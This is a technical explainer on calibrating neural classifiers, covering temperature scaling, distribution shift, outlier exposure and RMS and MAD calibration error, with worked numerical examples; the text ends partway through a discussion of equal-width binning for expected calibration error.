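# Calibration error under distribution shift: temperature scaling, RMS calibration error and outlier exposure in neural classifiers

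## Confidence, calibration and kinds of distribution shift

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as scans into diagnoses or news articles into topics. It also gives each answer a probability, called its confidence, which people often need when deciding how to act on the answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an automated diagnosis that should go to a human doctor when the network's confidence is low. This rule works only if the confidence matches how often the network is right. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

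Meteorologists were already checking forecasts this way in 1920. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reprints a table from that year that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so the forecasts in that range were slightly too low. The check needs many forecasts, because a single forecast of a 45% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and dry weather.

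Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were more confident than accurate, and that temperature scaling, a correction with a single adjustable number, removed most of the excess confidence. They tested the correction on images from the same source as those they used to fit it. In practice the source changes, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or someone shows an animal classifier a bicycle. For inputs like the bicycle, which belong to none of the classifier's classes, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training the network on a large, varied collection of images from outside its classes and penalizing it unless it spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes.

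### From an image to a confidence

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and frog, and one photograph of a cat. The layers of the network turn the pixels into three raw scores, one per class, which are the logits. Suppose they come out as 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. Logits can be any real numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

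pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

where zᵢ is the logit of class i and k is the number of classes. The exponentials here are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, cat, and the confidence is that probability, 0.844.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, and the gap of 2 between cat and dog makes cat exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as dog whatever the third logit is. The probabilities must also sum to one, so with k classes the largest is at least 1/k, which is a third in this example and 0.1 with ten classes. The output has no option for "none of these", so the classifier labels a photograph of a bicycle as a cat, a dog or a frog, with a confidence of at least a third.

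### What calibration requires

Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted class and C for the confidence. The classifier is calibrated if

P(Y = Ŷ | C = c) = c

for every confidence c that it gives. Guo and colleagues put it in counts: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be right. Since confidence varies continuously, hardly any two images share exactly the same value, and in practice researchers group images of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

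The formula covers only the top label. A stricter definition covers the whole probability vector. Among all inputs that receive 70% for the first class, 10% for the second and 20% for the third, the true classes should occur in those proportions. An overview of calibration by the German organisation appliedAI illustrates the difference with a car's vision system that is 60% confident the object ahead is a frog and puts the other 40% on either "cat" or "human". The driver would want the car to behave differently in the two cases, but top-label calibration doesn't guarantee that the 40% is divided accurately among the other classes.

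Calibration of the whole vector of predicted probabilities is very hard to check. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to tell a perfectly calibrated classifier from a badly calibrated one grows exponentially with the number of classes. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) consider the task infeasible with as few as four or five classes. Most experiments therefore measure calibration only for the top label.

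Papers use the term "top-label calibration" differently. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) uses it for the formula above. Gupta and Ramdas call that formula "confidence calibration", as Silva Filho and colleagues do, and keep "top-label" for a version that must hold separately for each predicted class. The distinction matters because the formula can hold on average even when the confidence is badly wrong for every patient. Suppose two types of patient are equally common, and a classifier diagnoses disease 1 in the first type and disease 2 in the second, each time with a confidence of 0.6. If the first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right, the average accuracy is 0.6 and the formula holds, but the confidence is far too high for the first type and far too low for the second. Gupta and Ramdas found a similar problem in a ResNet-50, a common image classifier.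 On test images with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched the average confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one of the classes and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

### Accuracy is a separate matter

Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a hospital has enough staff to review half the cases, it may as well choose them at random, and it will catch about 150 of the 300 mistakes.

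A second classifier also gets 700 right. It gives 500 answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which 475 are right, and 500 with a confidence of 0.45, of which 225 are right, so it is calibrated too. Sending the 500 less confident answers to a person catches 275 of the 300 mistakes.

A classifier can also be perfectly accurate but very poorly calibrated. appliedAI describes one that is always right but whose confidence is just above 1/k, when it should be 1.

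### Scores that reward truthful probabilities

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score each measure both calibration and the ability to separate good answers from bad. The NLL of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the true class. For the photograph above, this is −ln 0.844 = 0.17 if the animal is a cat and −ln 0.114 = 2.17 if it is a dog. The Brier score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The same prediction scores 0.04 if the animal is a cat and 1.50 if it is a dog. Both scores are averaged over a test set, and lower is better. The Brier score of a prediction cannot exceed 2, but the NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average NLL.

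The NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise their average. Suppose that 70% of the images resembling a given one show cats and 30% show dogs, and that the classifier gives cat the probability p. Its average NLL on these images is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), or p = 0.7. Its average Brier score is 0.42 + 2(p − 0.7)², which is also lowest at p = 0.7. Raising p to 0.9 increases the NLL from 0.61 to 0.76 and the Brier score from 0.42 to 0.50. A penalty equal to the distance between p and the outcome is not strictly proper, because its average is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when the classifier gives cat a probability of 1.

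A good NLL or Brier score does not prove that a classifier is calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues split each score into calibration loss, which comes from probabilities that do not match the frequencies, and refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probabilities to inputs of different classes. In their worked example of ten inputs, a Brier score of 0.71 splits into 0.19 of calibration loss and 0.52 of refinement loss, and an NLL of 1.12 splits into 0.29 and 0.83. The two hypothetical classifiers with 700 right answers have no calibration loss. When they are scored on whether each answer is right, the first gets a Brier score of 0.42 and the second about 0.30, so the difference is entirely refinement loss.

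### Training, calibration and test data

Networks trained to minimise the NLL become overconfident even though the NLL is minimised by truthful probabilities, because this holds only on average over the whole population and a network is trained only on a sample. Guo and colleagues explain that once the network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can lower the training NLL further only by becoming more confident. In their experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the NLL on test images got worse late in training while the share of misclassified test images fell from 29% to 27%.

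Confidence on the training images is therefore a poor guide to confidence on new ones, and a correction needs labelled examples that the network has not learned from. Experimenters divide their data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the network's weights and the calibration data, which many papers call the validation set, to fit the temperature, the one number by which temperature scaling divides the logits. They use the test data only for measurement, since anything fitted to them would look better than it is. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. Hendrycks and colleagues also held back 5,000 training examples for most of their image classifiers and 10,000 for the largest.

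Guo and colleagues state that this procedure assumes all three parts come from the same distribution. The temperature that suits the calibration data should then suit the test data, apart from sampling noise. The procedure does not account for data from a different distribution.

### Three things called "out-of-distribution"

Data can differ from the training distribution in several ways, and researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" inconsistently to describe them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, applies it to both altered inputs and new classes. *COOkeD* (2025), a detection paper, treats a familiar class in unfamiliar lighting or style as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle it. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), most detection research follows the narrower usage, with exceptions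 in fields such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might reject anything that differs from its training data. For calibration, it is best to ask what counts as a correct answer under each kind of shift.

| Case | What changes | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted data | The look of the inputs | Blur, a new scanner, a new hospital | The same class as before |
| Changed class frequencies | How common each class is | A clinic where the disease is four times as common | The same class as before |
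| Outliers | The classes themselves | A bicycle shown to an animal classifier | None, so every answer is wrong |

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the relation between an input and its class does not. The correct label for a blurred photograph of a cat is still "cat", even if the blur is too heavy for a person to recognize the animal. Accuracy usually drops under such a shift, and confidence must drop with it for the classifier to stay calibrated. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, and illustrates how a shift can move inputs closer to the boundary between classes, where mistakes are more likely.

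Such a shift can break calibration even if the classifier and the diseases it diagnoses stay the same. In Gupta and Ramdas's example, if the first type of patient grows from half of all patients to three quarters, accuracy at a confidence of 0.6 falls from 0.6 to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4. Confidence matched accuracy before the shift only because the two types of patient were equally common.

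In label shift, also called prior shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. (Yang and colleagues instead use "label shift" for the arrival of new classes.) This is the easiest of the three cases to handle if the original probabilities were calibrated and the new frequencies are known. Suppose a two-class classifier is trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, then used in a clinic with four sick patients for every healthy one. Each patient's odds of being sick quadruple, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.8 and a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.5. Silva Filho and colleagues make the equivalent adjustment by lowering the threshold for a positive answer from 0.5 to 0.2.

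Measuring calibration on outliers requires a convention for scoring predictions, because an outlier's true class is not one the classifier can predict. Hendrycks and colleagues count every prediction on an outlier as a mistake. Accuracy on outliers is then zero at every confidence level, so the ideal confidence is also zero, which a softmax cannot reach. This convention has a large effect on measured calibration when the data mix ordinary images and outliers. If a classifier is right on 80% of the ordinary images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, and an equal number of outliers also receive 0.8, accuracy at that level is 40%. One could object that the classifier should decline to answer on outliers, and Yang and colleagues do hold that a model should make no prediction on new classes. Without a reject option, though, a classifier can only give a low confidence, which is ambiguous. Li,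 Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to treating high uncertainty as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. A murky photograph that might show a cat or a dog also deserves a low confidence, even though it belongs to one of the classes.

Real data usually mix the three cases. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and altered appearance as independent changes, so an input can show both. House-number photographs, a common source of outliers for classifiers of animals and vehicles, differ from the training images in both subject and style. A new hospital may bring a different scanner, a different mix of diseases and a few patients with a disease the classifier has no class for.

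## How temperature scaling changes a classifier's confidence

Temperature scaling changes a classifier's confidence without retraining the network. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

or softmax(z/T) for short. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Take a photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog. A temperature of 2 halves them to 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probability of cat falls from 0.867 to 7.39/11.11 = 0.665.

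| T | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |

At T = 1, cat is 7.4 times as probable as dog, and at T = 2 it is 2.7 times as probable, which is the square root of 7.4. In general, the ratio of two classes' probabilities at temperature T is their ratio at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. Temperature scaling therefore also works on a classifier that returns only probabilities, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results gives the same output as dividing the logits by T before the softmax.

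As the temperature T approaches zero, the gaps between the scaled logits grow without limit and the probability of the top class approaches 1, however small its lead. As T grows, all the scaled logits approach zero and the probability of each class approaches 1/k, where k is the number of classes.

Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so cat has the highest probability at every temperature. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't change any predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

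Temperature scaling can, however, change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose the top logit for image A exceeds the other two by 2 and 10, and the top logit for image B exceeds both of the others by 3. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.88 for A and 0.91 for B, but at T = 3 they are 0.65 for A and 0.58 for B. A hospital that sends the classifier's least confident diagnoses to a doctor could therefore send different cases after temperature scaling. This can't happen with only two classes, because confidence then depends on a single gap between logits.

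### Fitting the temperature

Experimenters choose the T that minimises the NLL on the calibration set, while the network's weights stay fixed. For one example with true class y, the NLL is

−z_y/T + ln(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

The algebra is simpler with β = 1/T, which multiplies the logits instead of dividing them. The derivative of the first term with respect to β is −z_y. The derivative of the second is p₁z₁ + … + pₖzₖ, the average of the logits weighted by their softmax probabilities. This is the logit that the true class would have on average if the softmax probabilities were correct. Averaged over the calibration set, the slope of the NLL is

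(mean expected logit) − (mean logit of the true class)

At the minimum, the slope is zero, so the two means are equal. In an overconfident classifier, the expected logit is too high because the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the top logit, but the true class often has a lower logit. Raising T shifts weight towards the lower logits, which reduces the expected logit until the two means are equal.

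In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) interpret the same condition in another way. At the best temperature, the NLL on the calibration set equals the average entropy of the predictions, which is the NLL we would expect if the predicted probabilities were the true ones.

The temperature is easy to fit. The second derivative of the NLL with respect to the inverse temperature β is the variance of the logits under the softmax, averaged over the examples. A variance is never negative, so the NLL is convex in β and a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. However, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, ran 1,365 experiments on tabular data and found that the code Guo and colleagues had released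 sometimes failed to converge. It raised the average test NLL by 0.028, while a better implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. The original code has since been repaired.

### A worked fit with two classes

Suppose a two-class classifier's top logit leads the other by exactly 3 on every example, and 80% of its predictions are right. Its confidence is always 1/(1 + exp(−3)) = 0.953, far above its accuracy of 0.80.

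The condition is easy to check when the top logit is 3 and the other is 0. The true class has the top logit in 80% of cases, so its mean logit is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. At T = 1, the expected logit under the softmax is 0.953 × 3 = 2.86. The two values are equal when the confidence is 0.8, which makes the top class four times as probable as the other. This requires exp(3/T) = 4, so T = 3/ln 4 ≈ 2.16.

The NLL falls from 0.65 at T = 1 to 0.50 at the fitted temperature, T = 2.16, then rises to 0.54 at T = 4. The average entropy is 0.19 at T = 1, far below the NLL. At the fitted temperature it is 0.50, which matches the NLL, as Mattei and Loureiro's condition requires.

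The same calculation can give a temperature below 1. If 98% of the predictions were right, the classifier would be slightly underconfident, and the fit would give T = 3/ln 49 = 0.77. If all of them were right, there would be no best temperature, because the NLL would keep falling as T approached zero. Mattei and Loureiro point out that this is most likely when the calibration set is too small. A classifier with an accuracy of 80% gets ten examples out of ten right about one time in nine, and the fit would then make it certain of everything. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, or smoothing the labels slightly so that no class has a frequency of zero.

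A few thousand calibration examples are plenty for fitting the temperature T, because it is a single number. With 5,000 examples, changing the measured accuracy by one standard error in either direction keeps the fitted T between about 2.11 and 2.22. With 100 examples, the range is about 1.8 to 2.6.

### From Platt scaling to temperature scaling

In the 1990s a popular classifier was the support vector machine, which gives a score for or against a class but no probability. Platt (1999) trained the machine first and then fitted an S-shaped curve that turns its score z into a probability:

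q = 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Platt scaling, which is still in common use, multiplies a classifier's score z by a number a and adds a number b. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0, where z is the difference between the two logits.

Temperature scaling is the simplest of three ways in which Guo and colleagues extended Platt scaling to many classes. They wrote that they knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea back to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the multiplier β to test whether two-class probabilities were calibrated. The probabilities pass if the estimate of β is near 1, and they "vary too much" if it is between 0 and 1. Medical researchers still use versions of Cox's test. The widely used Python library scikit-learn now offers three calibration methods: temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic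 regression.

Neural networks did not always need this correction. Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 comparison by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana in which neural networks were well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues also found that LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy on CIFAR-100. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

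In experiments that changed one factor at a time to find the cause of poor calibration, calibration got worse as a ResNet became deeper or wider. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier, also worsened calibration in a six-layer network, even though it slightly improved accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that network designers had been using less, improved calibration. Increasing it kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy, so someone who tunes a network for accuracy alone will probably use too little weight decay for good calibration.

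Guo and colleagues suspect that large networks overfit the NLL, but they do not claim that any of these changes causes overconfidence. In line with their suspicion, the best temperature rose throughout training on CIFAR-100 while the entropy of the uncorrected predictions fell. Mattei and Loureiro think the full explanation is more complicated. Large networks can fit their training data completely and still do well on new data, and theoretical work on logistic regression has found that calibration does not simply get worse as parameters are added. Temperature scaling corrects the logits regardless of what made them too large.

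### A higher temperature always means more uncertainty

The entropy of a prediction is −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ). It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln k, when all classes are equally probable. For the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 0, the entropy rises from 0.44 at T = 1 to 0.83 at T = 2, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of the softmax, whatever the logits. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the inverse temperature β is −β times the variance of the logits under the softmax, so it can't be positive.

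A stronger result, which they trace to work by Marshall and Olkin in 1965, applies to more measures than entropy. As T rises, the combined probability of the k most probable classes falls, for every k smaller than the number of classes. For the photograph, the combined probability of the top two classes falls from 0.984 at T = 1 to 0.910 at T = 2. Any reasonable measure of how spread out the probabilities are must therefore increase.

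Raising the temperature T above 1 makes each prediction less certain, but it can move the average prediction over a dataset further from an even split between classes. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives cat a probability of 0.98 on one image and 0.26 on each of two others, for an average of 0.5. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.875 and 0.37, and the average rises to 0.54. Someone who uses the probabilities to estimate how common each class is should therefore check those estimates again after scaling.

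Among all probability vectors with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled prediction is the closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Mattei and Loureiro take this result from older mathematics, and it holds when the original prediction has a single most probable class and gives no class a probability of zero. Guo and colleagues derive temperature scaling from a related principle. They show that softmax(z/T) gives the probabilities with the highest total entropy for which the mean expected logit equals the mean logit of the true class.

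### The only linear correction that keeps every prediction

A more general correction multiplies the vector of logits z by a k × k matrix W, adds a vector of offsets b, and applies the softmax to Wz + b, so each new logit can depend on all the original ones. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W has 1/T on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is zero. Mattei and Loureiro prove that any such correction that never changes the predicted class, whatever the logits are, gives the same probabilities as temperature scaling.

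The proof uses simple logit vectors to narrow down the possible transformations. If all logits are zero, the classes tie, and they must still tie afterwards, so the offsets in b must all be equal. Next, suppose classes 1 and 2 tie for the top with logits of 1 and all other logits are zero. If class 3's logit is also raised to 1, all three classes must tie, so class 3's logit must add the same amount to class 1 as to class 2. By the same argument, each class's logit adds an equal amount to all the other classes. Adding the same amount to every class doesn't change the softmax, so the only remaining effect is an extra multiple of each class's own logit. This multiple must be the same for every class to preserve a tie among all of them, and positive to keep the top class on top, so it can be written as 1/T.

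The theorem covers every possible vector of logits, including exact ties. A real network produces only some of these vectors, so another correction may well leave all the predictions on a particular test set unchanged. The theorem does not cover nonlinear corrections, some of which preserve every prediction and are more flexible than a single temperature.

Temperature scaling keeps every prediction the same, which is not always desirable. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, one of the more general corrections lowered a news classifier's error from 2.97% to 2.83%. But changing the predictions of a very accurate network risks introducing more errors than it fixes, and Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling for such networks.

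### Corrections with more parameters

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, which makes 2k parameters. Matrix scaling fits all of W and b, which makes k² + k parameters. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dirichlet calibration, which has the same number of parameters as matrix scaling but uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the logits, so it also works for classifiers that have no logits.

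| Method | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

With 100 classes and the usual 5,000 calibration images, matrix scaling has about two parameters for each image. Silva Filho and colleagues compare it to adding another layer to the network, with the same risk of overfitting. Guo and colleagues saw this overfitting on CIFAR-100, where matrix scaling raised the error of the 110-layer ResNet from 28% to 39%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it did not converge. Vector scaling avoided these problems, but its fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so it did almost the same as temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, even with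 a penalty on large parameters.

Kull and colleagues disagreed, and their results partly support them. They penalised the offsets and the entries of W that mix different classes, but not each class's own multiplier. On 14 image networks, matrix scaling with this penalty had the best average rank by negative log-likelihood (NLL). For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the NLL was 0.382 without correction, 0.191 with temperature scaling and 0.182 with the penalised matrix, so temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement by fitting a single number. Dirichlet calibration with the same penalty had a worse NLL than temperature scaling on five of the six CIFAR-100 networks. In six of the 14 networks, the penalty pushed the matrix entries that mix classes almost to zero.

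Berta and colleagues add penalties to matrix scaling that depend on the number of classes and calibration examples. They apply temperature scaling first, then let the matrix depart from it only as far as the data justify. In their tabular experiments, plain matrix scaling made the test NLL worse on almost half of the datasets, while their version lowered it by 0.021 on average, against 0.015 for temperature scaling. Theirs was also the only method whose advantage over every other method was statistically significant. The results for image networks were closer. On a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, temperature scaling lowered the NLL by 0.961 and their version by 0.970, although for the old LeNet the figures were 0.134 and 0.273. Dirichlet calibration did poorly in their tests, but they gave it one fixed penalty because tuning it for each dataset, as Kull and colleagues recommend, would have taken too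 long.

They also explain why the ideal correction need not be linear. For example, a two-class classifier's logit for cat might follow a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 1 on cats, and a wider one with mean −2 and variance 4 on everything else. If both groups are equally common, Bayes' rule gives an image with a logit of 4 a 0.96 probability of being a cat. At a logit of 6 the probability is only 0.67, because the cat curve falls faster than the wider curve between these values. The correct log-odds contain a squared term, which disappears only if the two variances are equal. Temperature scaling cannot reproduce this drop in probability, since it always gives cat a higher probability when the logit for cat is higher. Mattei and Loureiro regard it as an open question why temperature scaling nevertheless works so well.

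Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the correction. It fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps that minimise the squared error. With more than two classes, it fits one function per class and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose four calibration images have predicted cat probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and only the second and fourth show cats, so the outcomes are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Because the function can't decrease, isotonic regression averages the middle two outcomes and gives corrected probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

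The number of steps is not fixed in advance, so the staircase can follow the noise in a small sample. Here a single image turns every probability of 0.2 or less into exactly zero, and if a later image in that range shows a cat, its NLL is infinite. Berta and colleagues report that isotonic regression did very badly by NLL for this reason, but was competitive with temperature scaling by Brier score. Machine Learning Mastery, a tutorial site, quotes Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's finding that isotonic regression can correct more kinds of distortion than Platt scaling but performs worse when data are scarce.

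### What one temperature cannot do

Temperature scaling uses only the logits, so two inputs with the same logits get the same confidence at every T. Suppose half the images in the example with a margin of 3 are sharp and half are blurred. The classifier is right on 98% of the sharp images and 62% of the blurred ones, or 80% overall. The fit again gives T = 2.16 and a confidence of 0.80 for every image. This is correct on average but 18 points too low for the sharp images and 18 points too high for the blurred ones. Separate temperatures of 0.77 and 6.1 would calibrate both groups, but the logits don't show which images are blurred. Matrix scaling and isotonic regression have the same limitation. Some later methods use a small network to compute a temperature for each input, which can help here only if the network receives more than the logits.

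A single temperature T cannot correct two groups of images whose calibration errors run in opposite directions, even if their logits differ. Suppose sharp images have a logit margin of 3, with 95% confidence and 99% accuracy, and blurred images have a margin of 1.5, with 82% confidence and 60% accuracy. Confidence should rise on the sharp images and fall on the blurred ones, but any T above 1 lowers both and any T below 1 raises both. With equal numbers of sharp and blurred images, the fit gives T = 1.3. Confidence on the blurred images falls to 76%, which is still too high, and confidence on the sharp images falls to 91%, further from their accuracy.

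Kull and colleagues found opposite errors of this sort in a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, the network's confidence was close to its accuracy overall, but it still overestimated the probability of one class and underestimated that of another. Vector scaling can correct such errors because it gives each class its own multiplier and offset. However, both methods can correct only errors that appear in the calibration set. If that set held only the sharp images from the last example, the fit would give T = 3/ln 99 = 0.65, and confidence on the blurred images would rise from 0.82 to 0.91, although only 60% of those answers are right.

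## How root mean square calibration error is computed

The root mean square (RMS) calibration error combines the gaps between confidence and accuracy into a single number. Researchers use it to compare classifiers and to see how much miscalibration remains after a correction such as temperature scaling. With Y, Ŷ and C again standing for the true class, the predicted class and the confidence, it is

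√E[(P(Y = Ŷ | C = c) − c)²]

P(Y = Ŷ | C = c) is the accuracy of answers with confidence c, so subtracting c gives the gap between accuracy and confidence. E averages the squared gaps over the classifier's confidences, so a confidence that occurs often counts for more. The square root turns the result back into a difference between probabilities. For example, a classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% right has an RMS error of 0.1, or 10%.

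The MAD calibration error averages the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones:

E[|P(Y = Ŷ | C = c) − c|]

A classifier rarely gives two images in a finite test set exactly the same confidence, so researchers estimate both errors by grouping images with similar confidence into bins.

### The estimator

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the test images by confidence and cut the sorted list into bins of about 100. In each bin they subtract the mean confidence from the accuracy and square the difference. They then multiply each squared gap by the bin's share of the images, add up the results and take the square root:

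√( Σᵢ (|Bᵢ|/n) × (accᵢ − confᵢ)² )

where |Bᵢ| is the number of images in bin i and n is the number in the whole test set. Suppose 400 test images give these four bins of 100:

| Bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |

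The squared gaps add up to 0.0231. Each bin holds a quarter of the images, so the mean squared gap is 0.0231/4 = 0.005775. The RMS error is the square root of this, 0.076, or 7.6%. The MAD error is the mean of the unsquared gaps, 0.29/4 = 0.0725, or 7.25%. This classifier is overconfident in every bin, but an underconfident one with gaps of the same size would have the same RMS and MAD errors.

Both the name and the binning procedure predate the work on outlier exposure. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, defined the RMS calibration error for yes-or-no predictions and estimated it from bins with equal numbers of predictions. If the last bin was smaller than the target size, they merged it with the one before, so with a target of 100 predictions the last bin could hold up to 199.

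Nguyen and O'Connor used the measure to compare two classifiers that predicted whether a tweet had originally contained a smiley. Naive Bayes had a slightly higher F1 score than logistic regression (73.8% against 72.9%), but its RMS calibration error was also higher (0.105 against 0.041).

They also tested programs that label each word of a text with one of 47 parts of speech, and counted each word as 47 separate predictions, one per label. Hendrycks and colleagues keep only one prediction per image, that the predicted class is right, and use its probability as the confidence. Results from the two schemes are not comparable, because at least 45 of a word's 47 probabilities must be below one half, and most are usually close to zero.

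### Why the RMS error is never below the MAD error

The mean of the squares of some numbers is never smaller than the square of their mean, and the difference between the two is the variance. Applied to the absolute gaps, this gives

RMS² = MAD² + variance of the absolute gaps

In the four-bin example, 0.005775 = 0.005256 + 0.000519. The two errors are equal only if the gap has the same size in every bin.

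The difference between the RMS and MAD calibration errors shows how unevenly the miscalibration is spread. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on house-number digits, applied temperature scaling, and tested it on equal numbers of digits and outliers. The RMS error was 22.3% and the MAD error 10.9%. A classifier would have the same two errors if it were off by 46 percentage points on 24% of its test images and perfectly calibrated on the rest. For their CIFAR-100 classifier, the errors were closer together, at 14.7% and 11.3%, equivalent to being off by 19 points on 59% of the images and perfectly calibrated on the rest.

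The MAD error is at least as large as the absolute difference between overall mean confidence and overall accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall figures but not in the MAD error. In the example, mean confidence is 0.7975 and accuracy is 0.725. The MAD error equals their difference, 0.0725, because all four gaps have the same sign.

### The squared error as part of the Brier score

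The square of the RMS calibration error is the calibration loss in a Brier score, which many writers call the reliability term. The score in question treats each answer as a forecast of the event "this answer is right". Take a group of answers with confidence c and accuracy a. A share a of them are right and have a squared error of (1 − c)², while the rest are wrong and have a squared error of c². The average is

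a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the refinement loss, which here depends only on accuracy. The average of the first term over all groups is the squared RMS calibration error.

For the third bin of the example, the left side is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, and the right side is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Over all four bins, the Brier score is 0.183, of which 0.006 is calibration and 0.177 is refinement, so perfect recalibration would lower the score by only about 3%. The Brier score defined earlier also counts the squared error for "wrong", which doubles every term. The two terms add up exactly to the score here because every answer in a bin has the same confidence, but they would not if confidence varied within a bin.

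In the NLL, the calibration loss is a Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of a squared gap. Nguyen and O'Connor preferred the squared gap because the logarithmic version can tend to infinity near a probability of zero. They suspected that this would cause trouble when both probabilities are only estimates. The MAD error is not a term in the Brier score, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that the MAD error is an improper scoring rule because it uses absolute differences.

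### Equal-count and equal-width bins

The expected calibration error (ECE) that Guo and colleagues use estimates the same quantity as the MAD error, the average absolute gap, but with different bins. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, so ten bins would run from 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, however many images fall in each. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019), the original definition of ECE did not settle how to choose the bins or handle more than two classes.

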